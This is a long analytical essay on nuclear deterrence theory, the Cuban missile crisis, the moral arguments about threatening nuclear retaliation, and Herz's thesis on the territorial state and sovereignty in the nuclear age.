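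A numerical example shows where Waltz and Russell disagreed. Suppose that in a game of chicken, a driver gains 1 point by winning, loses 1 by swerving alone, and loses 10 in a crash, while neither driver gains or loses if both swerve. If the other driver goes straight one time in ten, swerving and going straight are equally good choices. When both drivers go straight at that rate, they crash once in a hundred games. If each driver loses 100 points in a crash instead, the same calculation gives one crash in 10,000 games. A worse disaster makes calculating players much more careful, as Waltz claimed, although the risk never reaches zero. Russell doubted that frightened and angry leaders would calculate in this way. A driver can also gain an advantage by convincing the other that he will not swerve, but the result is fatal if both try it.

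Herz worried that in a nuclear security dilemma, a government might mistake its rival's precaution for the start of an attack and decide to strike first. Waltz replies that striking first makes sense only if it can disarm the enemy, so forces that can survive a first strike remove the temptation. This is a good answer where both sides have such forces, but it was doubtful that the Soviet Union did in 1962, because it had few missiles that could reach the United States.

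That was one reason Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October 1962. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted air strikes followed by an invasion, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and the next day he also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

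On 27 October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev came closest to losing control of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had expected to retaliate if this happened, but he held back. Another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory after a navigational error, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word," Kennedy remarked. At sea, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him.

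That evening Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba on 28 October.

Waltz took the Cuban missile crisis as proof of caution: "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" Jervis likewise thought that the outcome looked increasingly like a compromise and that the superpowers had not behaved like reckless teenagers. The evidence supports this view of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Both made concessions, even though Kennedy had far more nuclear weapons. But their restraint could not protect against dangers they didn't know about. American officials who favoured invasion were unaware that the Soviet force in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range rockets, which it might have used against a landing. Kennedy later put the chance of war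 at between one in three and even.

### Organisations, accidents and luck

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate first published in 1995, Waltz argues that more nuclear states may be better, and the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that more will be worse. Sagan objects that Waltz treats a state as if it were one sensible person, when the weapons are looked after by military organisations with their own routines and interests.

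Sagan expected three kinds of trouble. Officers may favour preventive war, because they tend to regard war as likely and would rather fight it early. Armed services may neglect to protect their weapons from attack. In the early 1950s, for example, it took outside analysts at RAND to show the US Air Force how vulnerable its bomber bases were. Finally, complicated systems produce accidents that nobody has planned for. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan collected examples from the Cuban crisis. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he had taken for an intruder, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, and pilots who believed that war had begun headed for the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors before an officer drove out and stopped them.

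Waltz replied that new nuclear states would have few weapons, which are easier to guard, and that fear would make their rulers guard them well. He could also point out that none of these accidents had caused a war. This gives his argument some support, because the interceptors could not have bombed the Soviet Union and several more things would have had to go wrong before a war began. Still, Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

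The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that we owe part of the nuclear peace to luck, by which he means outcomes that did not depend on anyone's control and sometimes depended on failures of control. People who study a crisis that ended well tend to credit good management. Defenders of deterrence can answer that luck and fear are hard to separate. If Arkhipov did argue for restraint, he surely had some idea of what a nuclear torpedo might start. This answer doesn't apply to the false alarm set off by a bear, because the pilots had no reason to doubt the alarm, and fear of nuclear war would not have corrected it.

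### Why the superpowers kept competing

The superpowers built larger arsenals than they would have needed if a secure retaliatory force were enough. Tannenwald lists President Nixon's belief in nuclear superiority, President Reagan's pursuit of missile defence, and the 2002 American withdrawal from the treaty restricting such defences.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that governments had good reasons for this, because a force that can survive an attack today may later become vulnerable. In the later Cold War, missiles became accurate enough to threaten protected silos, and the US Navy learned to track Soviet submarines. Lieber and Press think states cannot rule out a disarming strike forever, though they do not think one would be easy or attractive. They also think a small arsenal discourages attack in peacetime, but once a war has started,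 the enemy has a strong motive to destroy it before anyone can use it. That is a serious problem for Waltz's advice, because new nuclear states usually begin with small arsenals.

In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Green acknowledges why the theory became popular. There had been no nuclear war since Nagasaki, and only two conventional wars between nuclear-armed states. But in the records of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, he found officials who competed hard because they thought the nuclear balance could shift and that a shift would matter politically.

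Waltz had called the superpowers' unneeded weapons a puzzle and said the explanation lay inside the two countries. Jervis blamed "conventionalization", the habit of applying pre-nuclear ideas to nuclear weapons. d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, restates another of Jervis's points: beliefs and symbols matter more when governments cannot test their strength in battle. A government may then buy a useless missile because its rival would see not having one as a sign of weakness.

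These replies explain some of the spending, but they require Waltz to say that leaders who understood perfectly well what a nuclear war would do also misunderstood for forty years how many weapons they needed. The two claims are compatible, since a mistake about procurement wastes money while a mistake about war could destroy the country. Even so, Lieber, Press and Green explain the arms race better. Waltz himself wrote that arms races make sense when a first-strike capability is within reach, and officials who thought it might come within reach were reasoning as he did. None of the three denies that nuclear weapons have made major war less likely, but they have shown that the peace has required more effort, and may be less durable, than Waltz supposed.

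### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so rival states have faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war were the same every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would be (1 − annual risk) raised to the 77th power.

| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of a war in the next 77 years |
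|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 1% | 46% | 54% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent. It does little to show which of the other two is right, because a peaceful outcome is only twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking all three risks equally likely should now give a probability of about 66 per cent to the lowest, 33 per cent to the middle one and 1 per cent to the highest. It would take about 330 peaceful years for the record to favour the lowest risk over the middle one by twenty to one. The difference between those two risks matters greatly for policy, as the last column of the table shows.

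The real risk has not been constant. If Kennedy's lower estimate was right, October 1962 alone carried a one-in-three chance of war, as much danger as 0.5 per cent a year over the whole period. The risk could also fall. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, argues that anarchy combined with nuclear arsenals portends an eventual nuclear war, since major war is by definition possible under anarchy. But a possible war becomes practically certain only if the annual risk does not fall fast enough. If it started at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth of its value every year, the chance of a war ever happening would be about 18 per cent. Waltz, who hopes that states learn caution, is in effect assuming that the risk falls in this way, while Craig needs a reason why it would level off.

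The record is also hard to interpret because only survivors can examine it. If a thousand histories each ran for 77 years with a 5 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, about 19 would escape it. If such a war left nobody to study it, every historian would live in one of those 19 and would see the same 77 years without nuclear war as historians in a much safer world. Some philosophers reply that being alive to ask the question is evidence of a lower risk, but the matter is not settled.

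The problem is smaller than it first appears, because most nuclear wars would leave many survivors, and we would know if one had happened. It is most serious for all-out war between the superpowers, which was the chief concern of Waltz and Jervis. It has little effect on the evidence from India and Pakistan, but both countries have had tested weapons for only 28 years, and even a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war would leave a 75 per cent chance of avoiding one over that time.

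## Moral limits on national survival

The peace that Waltz and Jervis credited to deterrence rests on a threat to kill millions of people who have no say in what their government does. Their theories did not depend on whether that threat was moral. The classical realists Niebuhr, Morgenthau and Herz could not avoid the question, although many readers believe that classical realists had no ethics. They thought a government must sometimes do wrong to save its people, and nuclear weapons made them ask how much wrong national survival could excuse.

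### The ethics of lesser evils

People often confuse classical realism with realpolitik, the extreme form of reason of state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to nineteenth-century German writers such as Heinrich von Treitschke the idea that states have a separate morality, in which their highest duty is to increase their own power. Even Machiavelli had admitted that the immoral acts he recommended were evil. Morgenthau rejected this double standard and applied the same morality to private and public life.

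Morgenthau did think that governments and individuals have different duties. In *Politics Among Nations* (1978), he allowed an individual to say "let justice be done, even if the world perish", but not a state, because it would be speaking for everyone in its care. Unlike an individual pacifist, a pacifist government gives up other people's lives. Morgenthau therefore called national survival a moral principle, and he judged statesmen by results. In his view, Neville Chamberlain had good motives for appeasing Hitler but helped to make the Second World War inevitable, while Churchill's policies were morally better even though his motives were narrower.

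Morgenthau described political ethics as "the ethics of doing evil" in an early work quoted by E-International Relations. A statesman has to choose the lesser evil, which is still an evil. According to *Death of the Statesman as Tragic Hero* (2016), *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946) presents the statesman as a tragic figure for this reason. Morgenthau later saw a weakness in this approach because of the Vietnam War. Once a government justifies a forbidden method in one emergency, its officials have a precedent for using it again.

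Lebow argues in *The Tragic Vision of Politics* that Morgenthau judged policies by more than their consequences. Morgenthau rejected the idea that the end justifies the means, because nobody can know an action's long-term results, and he thought some ends and means were simply unacceptable. One of his examples was the Tehran conference of 1943, where Stalin proposed shooting 50,000 German officers after the war and Churchill angrily left the table. Such moral limits are compatible with judging policies by their consequences if the limits rule out some policies and leaders choose prudently among the rest.

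Morgenthau had always held that a government may do evil only if doing so benefits the people in its care, and a thermonuclear war would kill them. His rejection of such a war, which Grieve-Carlson reports, therefore followed from the ethics he already held.

### "Death in the Nuclear Age"

In September 1961 Morgenthau published a more ambitious argument, "Death in the Nuclear Age", in the magazine *Commentary*. The essay starts with how people come to terms with dying. Believers can expect an afterlife, but in a secular age most people must find meaning elsewhere.

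Sacrifice can give a death meaning. Arms Control Wonk's *From Here to Eternity* (2018) reproduces extracts in which Morgenthau gives the examples of Leonidas at Thermopylae and Socrates drinking the hemlock. Each was an identifiable person who could have lived and chose to die. Remembrance can also give a death meaning. In the *Iliad*, Achilles avenges Patroclus and Priam mourns Hector. If everyone who could remember these men had died at the same moment, only the number of the dead would be left.

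The victims of a nuclear war do not choose to die, and if the war is large enough, nobody survives to remember them. Morgenthau concluded: "Nuclear destruction destroys the meaning of death by depriving it of its individuality." He complained that people still treated nuclear war as a larger version of earlier mass killing.

The point about choice also applies to conventional bombing, since the people who burned in Hamburg in 1943 had no more choice than the people of Hiroshima. The loss of remembrance would be new, but it would happen only if almost nobody survived. Morgenthau's argument also concerns the meaning of death rather than the wrongness of killing. Someone who thinks a forgotten death can be as noble as a famous one still has every reason to oppose killing 100 million people.

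### Hook's reply

The philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist who had become a fierce anti-communist, debated Morgenthau in *Commentary* that October. The historian H. Stuart Hughes and the novelist C. P. Snow also took part. A few months later Hook restated his case in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a symposium in *Partisan Review*. He believed there would be no nuclear war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons, and referred readers to the *Commentary* discussion for his reasons. If war came anyway, he thought it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict the end of all life and civilisation.

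Hook also called it a "monstrous doctrine" that right and wrong lose their meaning unless somebody is certain to survive. He argued that passengers on a sinking ship with no hope of rescue still may not trample one another on the way to the lifeboats. He admired the Jews who fought in the Warsaw Ghetto even though they had almost no chance. He also asked why anyone had been expected to die resisting Hitler if the fear of death justified giving in to Moscow.

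Hook was right that moral judgments still apply when nobody will survive, but then they apply to a government whose decisions would bring that about. His examples are also poor parallels for a war that nobody survives. The ghetto fighters chose to risk their own lives, when the Nazis were already deporting their neighbours to death camps, and later generations have remembered them. Their deaths therefore met both of Morgenthau's conditions, choice and remembrance.

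The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1962) drew a distinction that Hook had missed, between risking one's own life for one's country and its descendants and risking "the very existence of the human species". She also suspected that people who said "better dead than red" privately expected civilisation to survive. Hook more or less openly said that he expected this, so much of his quarrel with Morgenthau was about what a nuclear war would do.

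In the same symposium, the sociologist Dennis Wrong (1962) agreed with Morgenthau that courage has no bearing on the mechanical killing of millions in a few seconds. But he noted that the claim "nothing would justify a nuclear war" does little more than rule out a first strike. A government still has to decide how much risk of war to accept in order to reduce the risk of Soviet expansion. Morgenthau's essay doesn't help with that decision. Hook had an answer, but it depended on his confidence in deterrence.

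### Anders and Herz

The German philosopher Günther Anders had argued in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb cannot be a means to anything. A means serves an end that outlasts it, as a house outlasts its scaffolding. If a government fights for freedom, there must be people left afterwards to be free. The bomb would destroy the end along with the enemy; in van Munster and Sylvest's summary, it is simply too big. Anders saw the same confusion in the arms race, where making the means had become an end in itself.

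Clausewitz's rule weighs the sacrifices made in a war against the value of its object. Anders made the stronger claim that an all-out nuclear war would leave nobody for whom the object had any value. This claim fails for any war that leaves the attacker's society working, and it applies only to exploding the bomb, not to owning it. Defenders of deterrence say that their means is the threat, and that their end, peace, is preserved as long as the threat works.

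In 1962 Herz wrote that thermonuclear war could now duplicate the "moral predicament" that the Nazi extermination camps had symbolised. The American critic Lewis Mumford suggested that a new edition of his history of technology would need a chapter on the world as an extermination camp. The comparison fits the victims' situation, because people in a target city would die for where they lived, whatever they had done and whether or not they resisted. But it is unfair to most of the governments concerned, because the Nazis wanted to kill the Jews, whereas a government that relies on deterrence hopes never to carry out its threat. Anders himself carefully discussed the differences between Auschwitz and Hiroshima.

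### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

In 1961 scientists had little evidence that nuclear war could end the human race. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 had warned that hydrogen bombs might do so, mainly through fallout. Official estimates of the dead were much lower, though still enormous. At congressional hearings in 1959, experts estimated that a Soviet attack would kill about 50 million Americans, out of fewer than 180 million, and injure another 20 million. In September 1961 the columnist Walter Lippmann gave a range of 30 to 70 million dead, in a passage quoted in Harry's Place's *From the Vaults*. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had expected American war plans to kill about 600 million people, a fifth of humanity.

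All these figures left out a great deal. Herman Kahn admitted that his study had not examined how the different effects of a war would interact, and Russell (1991), in *Science, Technology, and Death in the Nuclear Age*, cites this admission in support of Morgenthau. Nobody could therefore confidently predict extinction, as Hook argued, or confidently rule it out.

Researchers largely overlooked the smoke from a nuclear war until 1982, when the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that it could block sunlight. Soot from burning cities can rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and stay there for years. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated that a 5,000-megaton war could lower temperatures in the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C, which they called nuclear winter. Their model left out winds and the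 heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter.

Later models made the effects last longer. Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in 2007 that 150 million tons of soot would cool the world by 7 to 8°C on average, more than the cooling of the last ice age, and that about half of this cooling would remain after ten years. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) then estimated how many people would starve:

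| War | Soot (million tons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These estimates assume that international trade in food stops, and they depend on how much soot rises high enough to affect the climate. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated a war with 100 small weapons and found little effect on the climate. Robock and colleagues objected that the team had modelled a suburban area with too little to burn. A 2025 report by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every step, from how cities burn to how societies would cope with failed harvests.

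Even under the worst of these estimates, more than a billion people would survive, so Morgenthau's claim about remembrance probably does not hold for any war that governments could fight today. The moral case against such a war does not depend on that claim. In the largest war in the table, most of the people who starved would be in countries that nobody had attacked. A government may claim the right to do evil for the people in its care, but that does not excuse starving billions of foreigners.

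### Can it be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a government that can probably prevent a terrible attack, but only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would do great harm and no good, so it would be wrong.

Most people accept that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. If I plan a murder and a traffic jam stops me, I am still guilty of planning it. But Kavka noted that an intention to retaliate has effects of its own, since a government forms it to avoid ever acting on it. He argued that if those effects are good enough, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He added that a fully rational and good leader could not form this intention, because she would know she had no reason to carry it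 out. She might then have a duty to make herself a worse person or to give the decision to someone who is worse.

Suppose a disarmed country faces a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 50 million people, an expected loss of 5 million lives. A threat to retaliate cuts the chance of attack to 1 per cent. Attack and retaliation together would kill 100 million people, so the expected loss is now 1 million. The threat looks justified, even though carrying it out would add 50 million deaths and save nobody.

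With these death tolls, the threat saves lives only if it brings the risk of attack below 5 per cent. If the exchange also caused a famine that raised the death toll to 5 billion, the risk would have to fall below 0.1 per cent. Nuclear winter therefore makes a large arsenal much harder to justify on Kavka's grounds, even if the arsenal deters very well.

Other critics reject the calculation altogether. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to making drivers careful by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car, which nobody would approve of even if road deaths fell to zero. Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that deterrence doesn't restrain its hostages, who go about their ordinary lives. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez went further than Ramsey in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that a nation may not intend to kill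 the innocent even conditionally, so the West should give up its deterrent even if this led to Soviet domination. Their position is consistent, but few governments would think they had the right to make that sacrifice for their citizens. Morgenthau's rule against sacrificing other people counts against both disarming in this way and fighting a nuclear war.

In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the US Catholic bishops tried to keep deterrence without the wrongful intention. They condemned any attack on cities and any first use of nuclear weapons, and doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited. They still gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", provided that its only purpose was to prevent nuclear attack, the arsenal was no larger than this required, and governments treated deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

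The Reagan administration assured the bishops that it did not target civilians as such. But the bishops noted that American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone, so the distinction between military and civilian targets would have meant little to people living there. If a country could not use its weapons without doing what the bishops condemned, it would have to bluff, and a bluff is hard to keep up when thousands of officers must train to carry out the threat.

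Wohlstetter and other supporters of counterforce also disliked threatening cities, as Crisis Magazine's *The New Nuclear Debates* points out, but they wanted accurate, low-yield weapons that a government could actually use. Such weapons would kill fewer people in each strike but might make the first strike easier to order, which was why the bishops opposed weapons built for fighting a nuclear war.

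The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) that motives, means and consequences all matter morally. He treated self-defence as a just but limited cause, and argued that governments should never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons and should minimise harm to innocent people. He also argued that they should reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term and their reliance on the weapons over time. These principles give a government a way to act while it still relies on deterrence, but the paradox remains because the government is still threatening something it ought not to do. The last two duties explain why sudden unilateral disarmament and indefinite reliance on deterrence could both be wrong.

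### Did moral restraint take hold?

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald argues that the United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War because a strong moral aversion to them developed, and leaders stopped regarding them as one option among others. Deterrence is a weak explanation, especially for 1991, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was unwilling to defend it. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they needed to destroy the "tabu" on using nuclear weapons, but by 1991 senior officials hardly considered using them.

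Caution can explain some of the same behaviour. Leaders may fear setting a precedent that their enemies could follow, and the weapons are often not very useful. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1991, had his staff examine a nuclear attack on Iraqi forces and learned that damaging one dispersed division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's complaint is better evidence for Tannenwald's argument, because he had no reason to want a taboo removed unless it was constraining him.

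Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) tested whether the American public shared this aversion. They gave a representative sample an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. In the story, the Joint Chiefs expected a nuclear strike and a conventional strike to kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers varied only the chances of success. When both strikes had a 90 per cent chance, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did. Most Americans seem to avoid nuclear weapons when they have an equally good alternative, which looks more like a preference than a taboo.

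Sagan and Valentino (2017) posed a much starker moral choice. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, the country's second-largest city. When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bombing. When it would kill 2 million, about 48 per cent still did, and roughly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president had ordered it. In another version, conventional bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 per cent preferred that to the march on Tehran.

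The gap between 67 and 56 per cent suggests some special aversion to nuclear weapons, but the respondents' willingness to kill foreign civilians had a much larger effect. Many thought ordinary Iranians shared the blame for what their government had done.

These experiments do not show that Tannenwald is wrong about presidents and their advisers, who have spent more time thinking about nuclear war than a survey allows and would have to live with the decision. Respondents also cannot know how they would feel after seeing pictures from Mashhad. But Tannenwald gives public opinion an important part in creating and sustaining the taboo. The surveys suggest that in a war with heavy losses a president could not count on voters to object, so restraint would have to come mainly from the president and his advisers.

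## Sovereignty and the state's power to protect its territory

Morgenthau excused some of the wrongs governments do because they act to protect their people. Herz asked whether governments could still provide that protection. In 1957 he argued that the modern state owed its authority to its power to keep foreign armies out, and that nuclear weapons had ended that power. He concluded that the state would lose its central place in politics. In 1968 he withdrew this forecast but kept most of the reasoning behind it.

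### Three meanings of sovereignty

The word sovereignty covers three things that a state can have separately. Legal independence means other states recognise a government as answering to no higher authority. Domestic control means the government can enforce its laws inside its borders. Protection means it can shield the people there from outside force. Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations after its central government collapsed in 1991, so it had legal independence with very little domestic control. Taiwan's government controls its island thoroughly, but only about a dozen states recognise it. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, has legal independence and domestic control but not much power to protect itself.

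Herz argued that a state's legal independence and domestic control depended on its ability to protect its territory, which he called territoriality or "impermeability" and often compared to a hard shell. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, Herz (1957) says he took this idea from the philosopher Leibniz, who was trying to work out which German princes counted as sovereign. Leibniz defined sovereignty as a lawful power to make subjects obey, held by a ruler whom nobody else can constrain except by war. His practical test was whether any superior had the right to keep a garrison in the prince's lands. Herz added that rulers in Leibniz's time were still subduing feudal lords at home, to whom the ruler's troops must have looked much like an occupying army. The same army therefore provided both protection and domestic control.

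### From the castle to the missile

In the Middle Ages a baron with a strong castle could defy his king, because sieges were slow and often failed. Cannon changed this in the fifteenth century. Kings could afford the guns, and the fortresses and standing armies needed to resist them, but most barons could not. The defended line therefore moved outwards from the castle wall to the frontier of the kingdom. The poet Ariosto blamed the gun on Beelzebub, and Herz likened his despair to what people felt about the bomb in the 1950s.

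International law changed too. During the religious wars of the early seventeenth century, Grotius thought a ruler might intervene abroad to defend another ruler's oppressed subjects. Barely fifty years later, Pufendorf rejected such intervention because he thought each sovereign had exclusive authority over his own territory. The new states also lasted. Apart from a few episodes such as Bismarck's annexations, Herz found only marginal cases in which a European state had disappeared completely. The League of Nations still took a state's ability to defend itself seriously enough to reject Liechtenstein's application for membership, but Herz noted that the United Nations hardly considered the matter.

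He thought four developments had broken the state's protective shell. Industrial countries came to depend on imported food and raw materials, so an enemy navy could starve a country whose army was still holding the frontier. Propaganda could win supporters for a foreign power inside the country. Bombers could fly over the army and attack the territory behind it. Benjamin Franklin had foreseen a similar threat in 1783, when he watched a balloon rise over Paris and wondered what prince could guard his whole country against ten thousand soldiers descending from the clouds.

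Blockade, propaganda and bombing weakened the state's protective shell, but an attacker still usually had to defeat the army to win. Allied bombers wrecked Germany's cities, but Germany fought on until Allied troops had overrun most of the country. With nuclear weapons, an attacker could destroy a country without defeating its army. "Today, with impermeability gone, insecurity is all pervading," Herz wrote in *International Politics in the Atomic Age*, as Stirk (2005) recounts in *John H. Herz*. Stirk also shows that Herz had argued in 1942, before the bomb existed, that competition between states had made the distinction between peace and war untenable. Nuclear weapons gave him the strongest example of a decline he had already noticed.

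His forecast followed in three steps:

1. In the long run, people accept the authority of whatever political unit can protect them.
2. The territorial state can no longer protect them.
3. The territorial state will therefore lose its authority to something else.

### From lost protection to lost authority

The second step is largely true of nuclear attack, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. When cannon made the castle useless, the king could protect the baron's tenants better than the baron could, and he owned the guns that could force the baron to submit. Nobody was in the king's position after 1945. The superpowers could promise to defend their allies, and Herz described their bases on allied territory as a new "bipolar territoriality". By Leibniz's garrison test, Poland had lost part of its sovereignty to Moscow. But the United States and the Soviet Union were as exposed to missiles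 as the countries they protected.

People also obey governments for reasons that have little to do with foreign armies. Governments run courts, pay pensions and punish people who break the law. Herz later observed that welfare had helped make Western states legitimate to their citizens. Even if an army cannot stop a missile, it can still stop a neighbour from invading, which is the more likely danger for most countries.

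Even the history of gunpowder only loosely supports Herz's first step, because a political unit can evidently last a long time without being able to defend itself. Germany still had some 300 small territories in the late eighteenth century, about three hundred years after siege guns had made most of their walls obsolete. These territories survived because larger states restrained one another or saw no reason to absorb them.

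Japan is the hardest case for Herz's argument, because it is the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack. Its government failed to protect Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a foreign army then occupied the country. Yet the Japanese did not transfer their loyalty to a larger political unit. Japan regained its independence in 1952 and governed itself, while leaving much of its defence to the United States.

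*The territorial trap* (Agnew, 1994) helps to explain why Herz's question was too simple. Agnew complains that scholars have mostly asked whether the territorial state will survive, and have paid much less attention to how the meaning of territorial rule changes over time. He cites Herz's 1957 article as the classic text in the debate about survival. Military alliances and common markets can separate powers that people usually expect one government to hold. In Japan's case, an ally took over much of the protection, while the Japanese government kept domestic control.

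### What Herz took back

In *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) withdrew his earlier forecast. He still thought that new weapons and other forms of penetration had undermined the old territorial state, but he was no longer sure that something very different would replace it. He saw signs of a "new territoriality" in which countries were becoming more self-reliant. *Polity*'s editors, who published the essay, praised him for admitting a mistake in print, but suspected that some readers, thinking of writers such as the historian Arnold Toynbee, would believe he had been right the first time. According to Stirk, Herz himself called the 1957 article "somewhat rash".

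One of his reasons was that long-range missiles had reduced the need for foreign bases. In the early 1950s American bombers needed airfields close to the Soviet Union, which gave the United States a strong motive to station forces in other countries. Long-range missiles could be launched from North Dakota. They completed the destruction of the state's ability to protect its territory, but they also removed one of the ways great powers had been intruding on that territory. France expelled American forces in 1966 and 1967 without losing its independence or being invaded.

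Herz also gave more weight to how little governments could use their nuclear weapons. The power to destroy every city in a country does not let a foreign government collect taxes there or choose its ministers. Nationalism made foreign rule harder still, because people who believed their nation had a right to its own state would fight for it, as the United States was finding in Vietnam. Herz now thought such loyalty could give a state some of the solidity it had once got from its frontiers.

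Herz concluded that it was probably "almost too late" for the new territoriality to develop, and that the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos" rather than a supranational order. In another essay of the same year, he called many of the new states "synthetic and nonviable" and wrote that the gap between their legal equality with the great powers and their actual strength had reached "fantastic proportions". A decade later, he described how population growth was moving people from fairly self-sufficient villages into cities, where they depended on governments that often could not provide for them. By the 1970s, he was worrying at least as much about domestic control as about protection, his original concern.

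The later fears were more accurate than the original forecast. Somalia, and Congo for much of its history, fit his description of states that exist in law but barely govern. But most of the states he thought unviable have survived.

### The record since 1957

Many people still fought and campaigned for a territorial state of their own, even if such states were losing their role. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and 82 at the end of 1957. By the end of 1968 it had 126, mainly because European empires had broken up, and it has had 193 since South Sudan joined in 2011.

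These numbers measure legal independence, so they do not refute what Herz wrote about protection. The American Interest's *The Dilemma of the Last Sovereign* (2005) goes too far in arguing that, because of interdependence, sovereignty for most states "now verges on being a legal fiction". Malawi can do little to influence world markets or deter a nuclear power, but its government can still pass laws and control its police, which it could not do as a British colony.

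Nuclear weapons may do little to help a state govern, as the French experience in Algeria shows. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, during a war to keep Algeria French. Two years later Algeria was independent. The bomb gave France more destructive power than it had ever had, but it was useless against guerrillas living among a population that France wanted to rule.

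Holsti (2000), in *The Paradoxes of Territoriality as an International Institution*, distinguishes the openness of borders from the strength of territory as an institution, by which he means the practices, ideas and norms that tie a state to a defined area. Satellites and electronic communication have made borders more transparent. But a government can lose track of what crosses its border while everyone still agrees where the border is and who has legal authority inside it. Holsti suggests that governments value their territory more as it becomes harder to close.

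Holsti's history also makes the old territorial state look less solid than Herz's image of a shell suggests. France and Spain agreed in 1659 to set up a commission to mark their border but did not draw a formal line until 1868. Eighteenth-century rulers treated land like family property, selling it, exchanging it or giving it away in marriage settlements. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves until nothing was left, and Napoleon cut Prussia to about half its size. Ordinary people had no say in these transfers. Holsti thinks nationalism changed this in the nineteenth century by connecting a people with its land, and that the territorial foundation of the state has "never been more institutionalized" than it is today.

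Governments still break the rule against conquest. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine since 2014. In both wars, conventional forces still decided who controlled the capital. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait within seven months of the invasion, and the Ukrainian army prevented Russia from taking Kyiv in 2022.

### Deterrence as a substitute for the shell

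Waltz and Jervis would say that Herz defined protection too narrowly, because a government that cannot stop a missile may still be able to deter an enemy from launching it. Stirk quotes a 1978 article in which Jervis described the effect of nuclear weapons as "the equivalent of the primacy of defence", because a state that can retaliate after any attack is about as safe as one with very strong defences. Craig likewise says Waltz treats deterrence as essentially a perfect form of defence.

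Herz had already doubted this because deterrence, unlike a wall, works only if the enemy decides not to attack. If each superpower wants to avoid a suicidal war but cannot be sure that its rival will act rationally, it must allow for an irrational attack. Its rival knows this and must allow for what the first might do out of fear, and so on without end. Herz thought that at some point "no sane calculations" would be possible. Forces that can survive a first strike greatly reduce this problem, but the outcome still depends on the enemy's choice.

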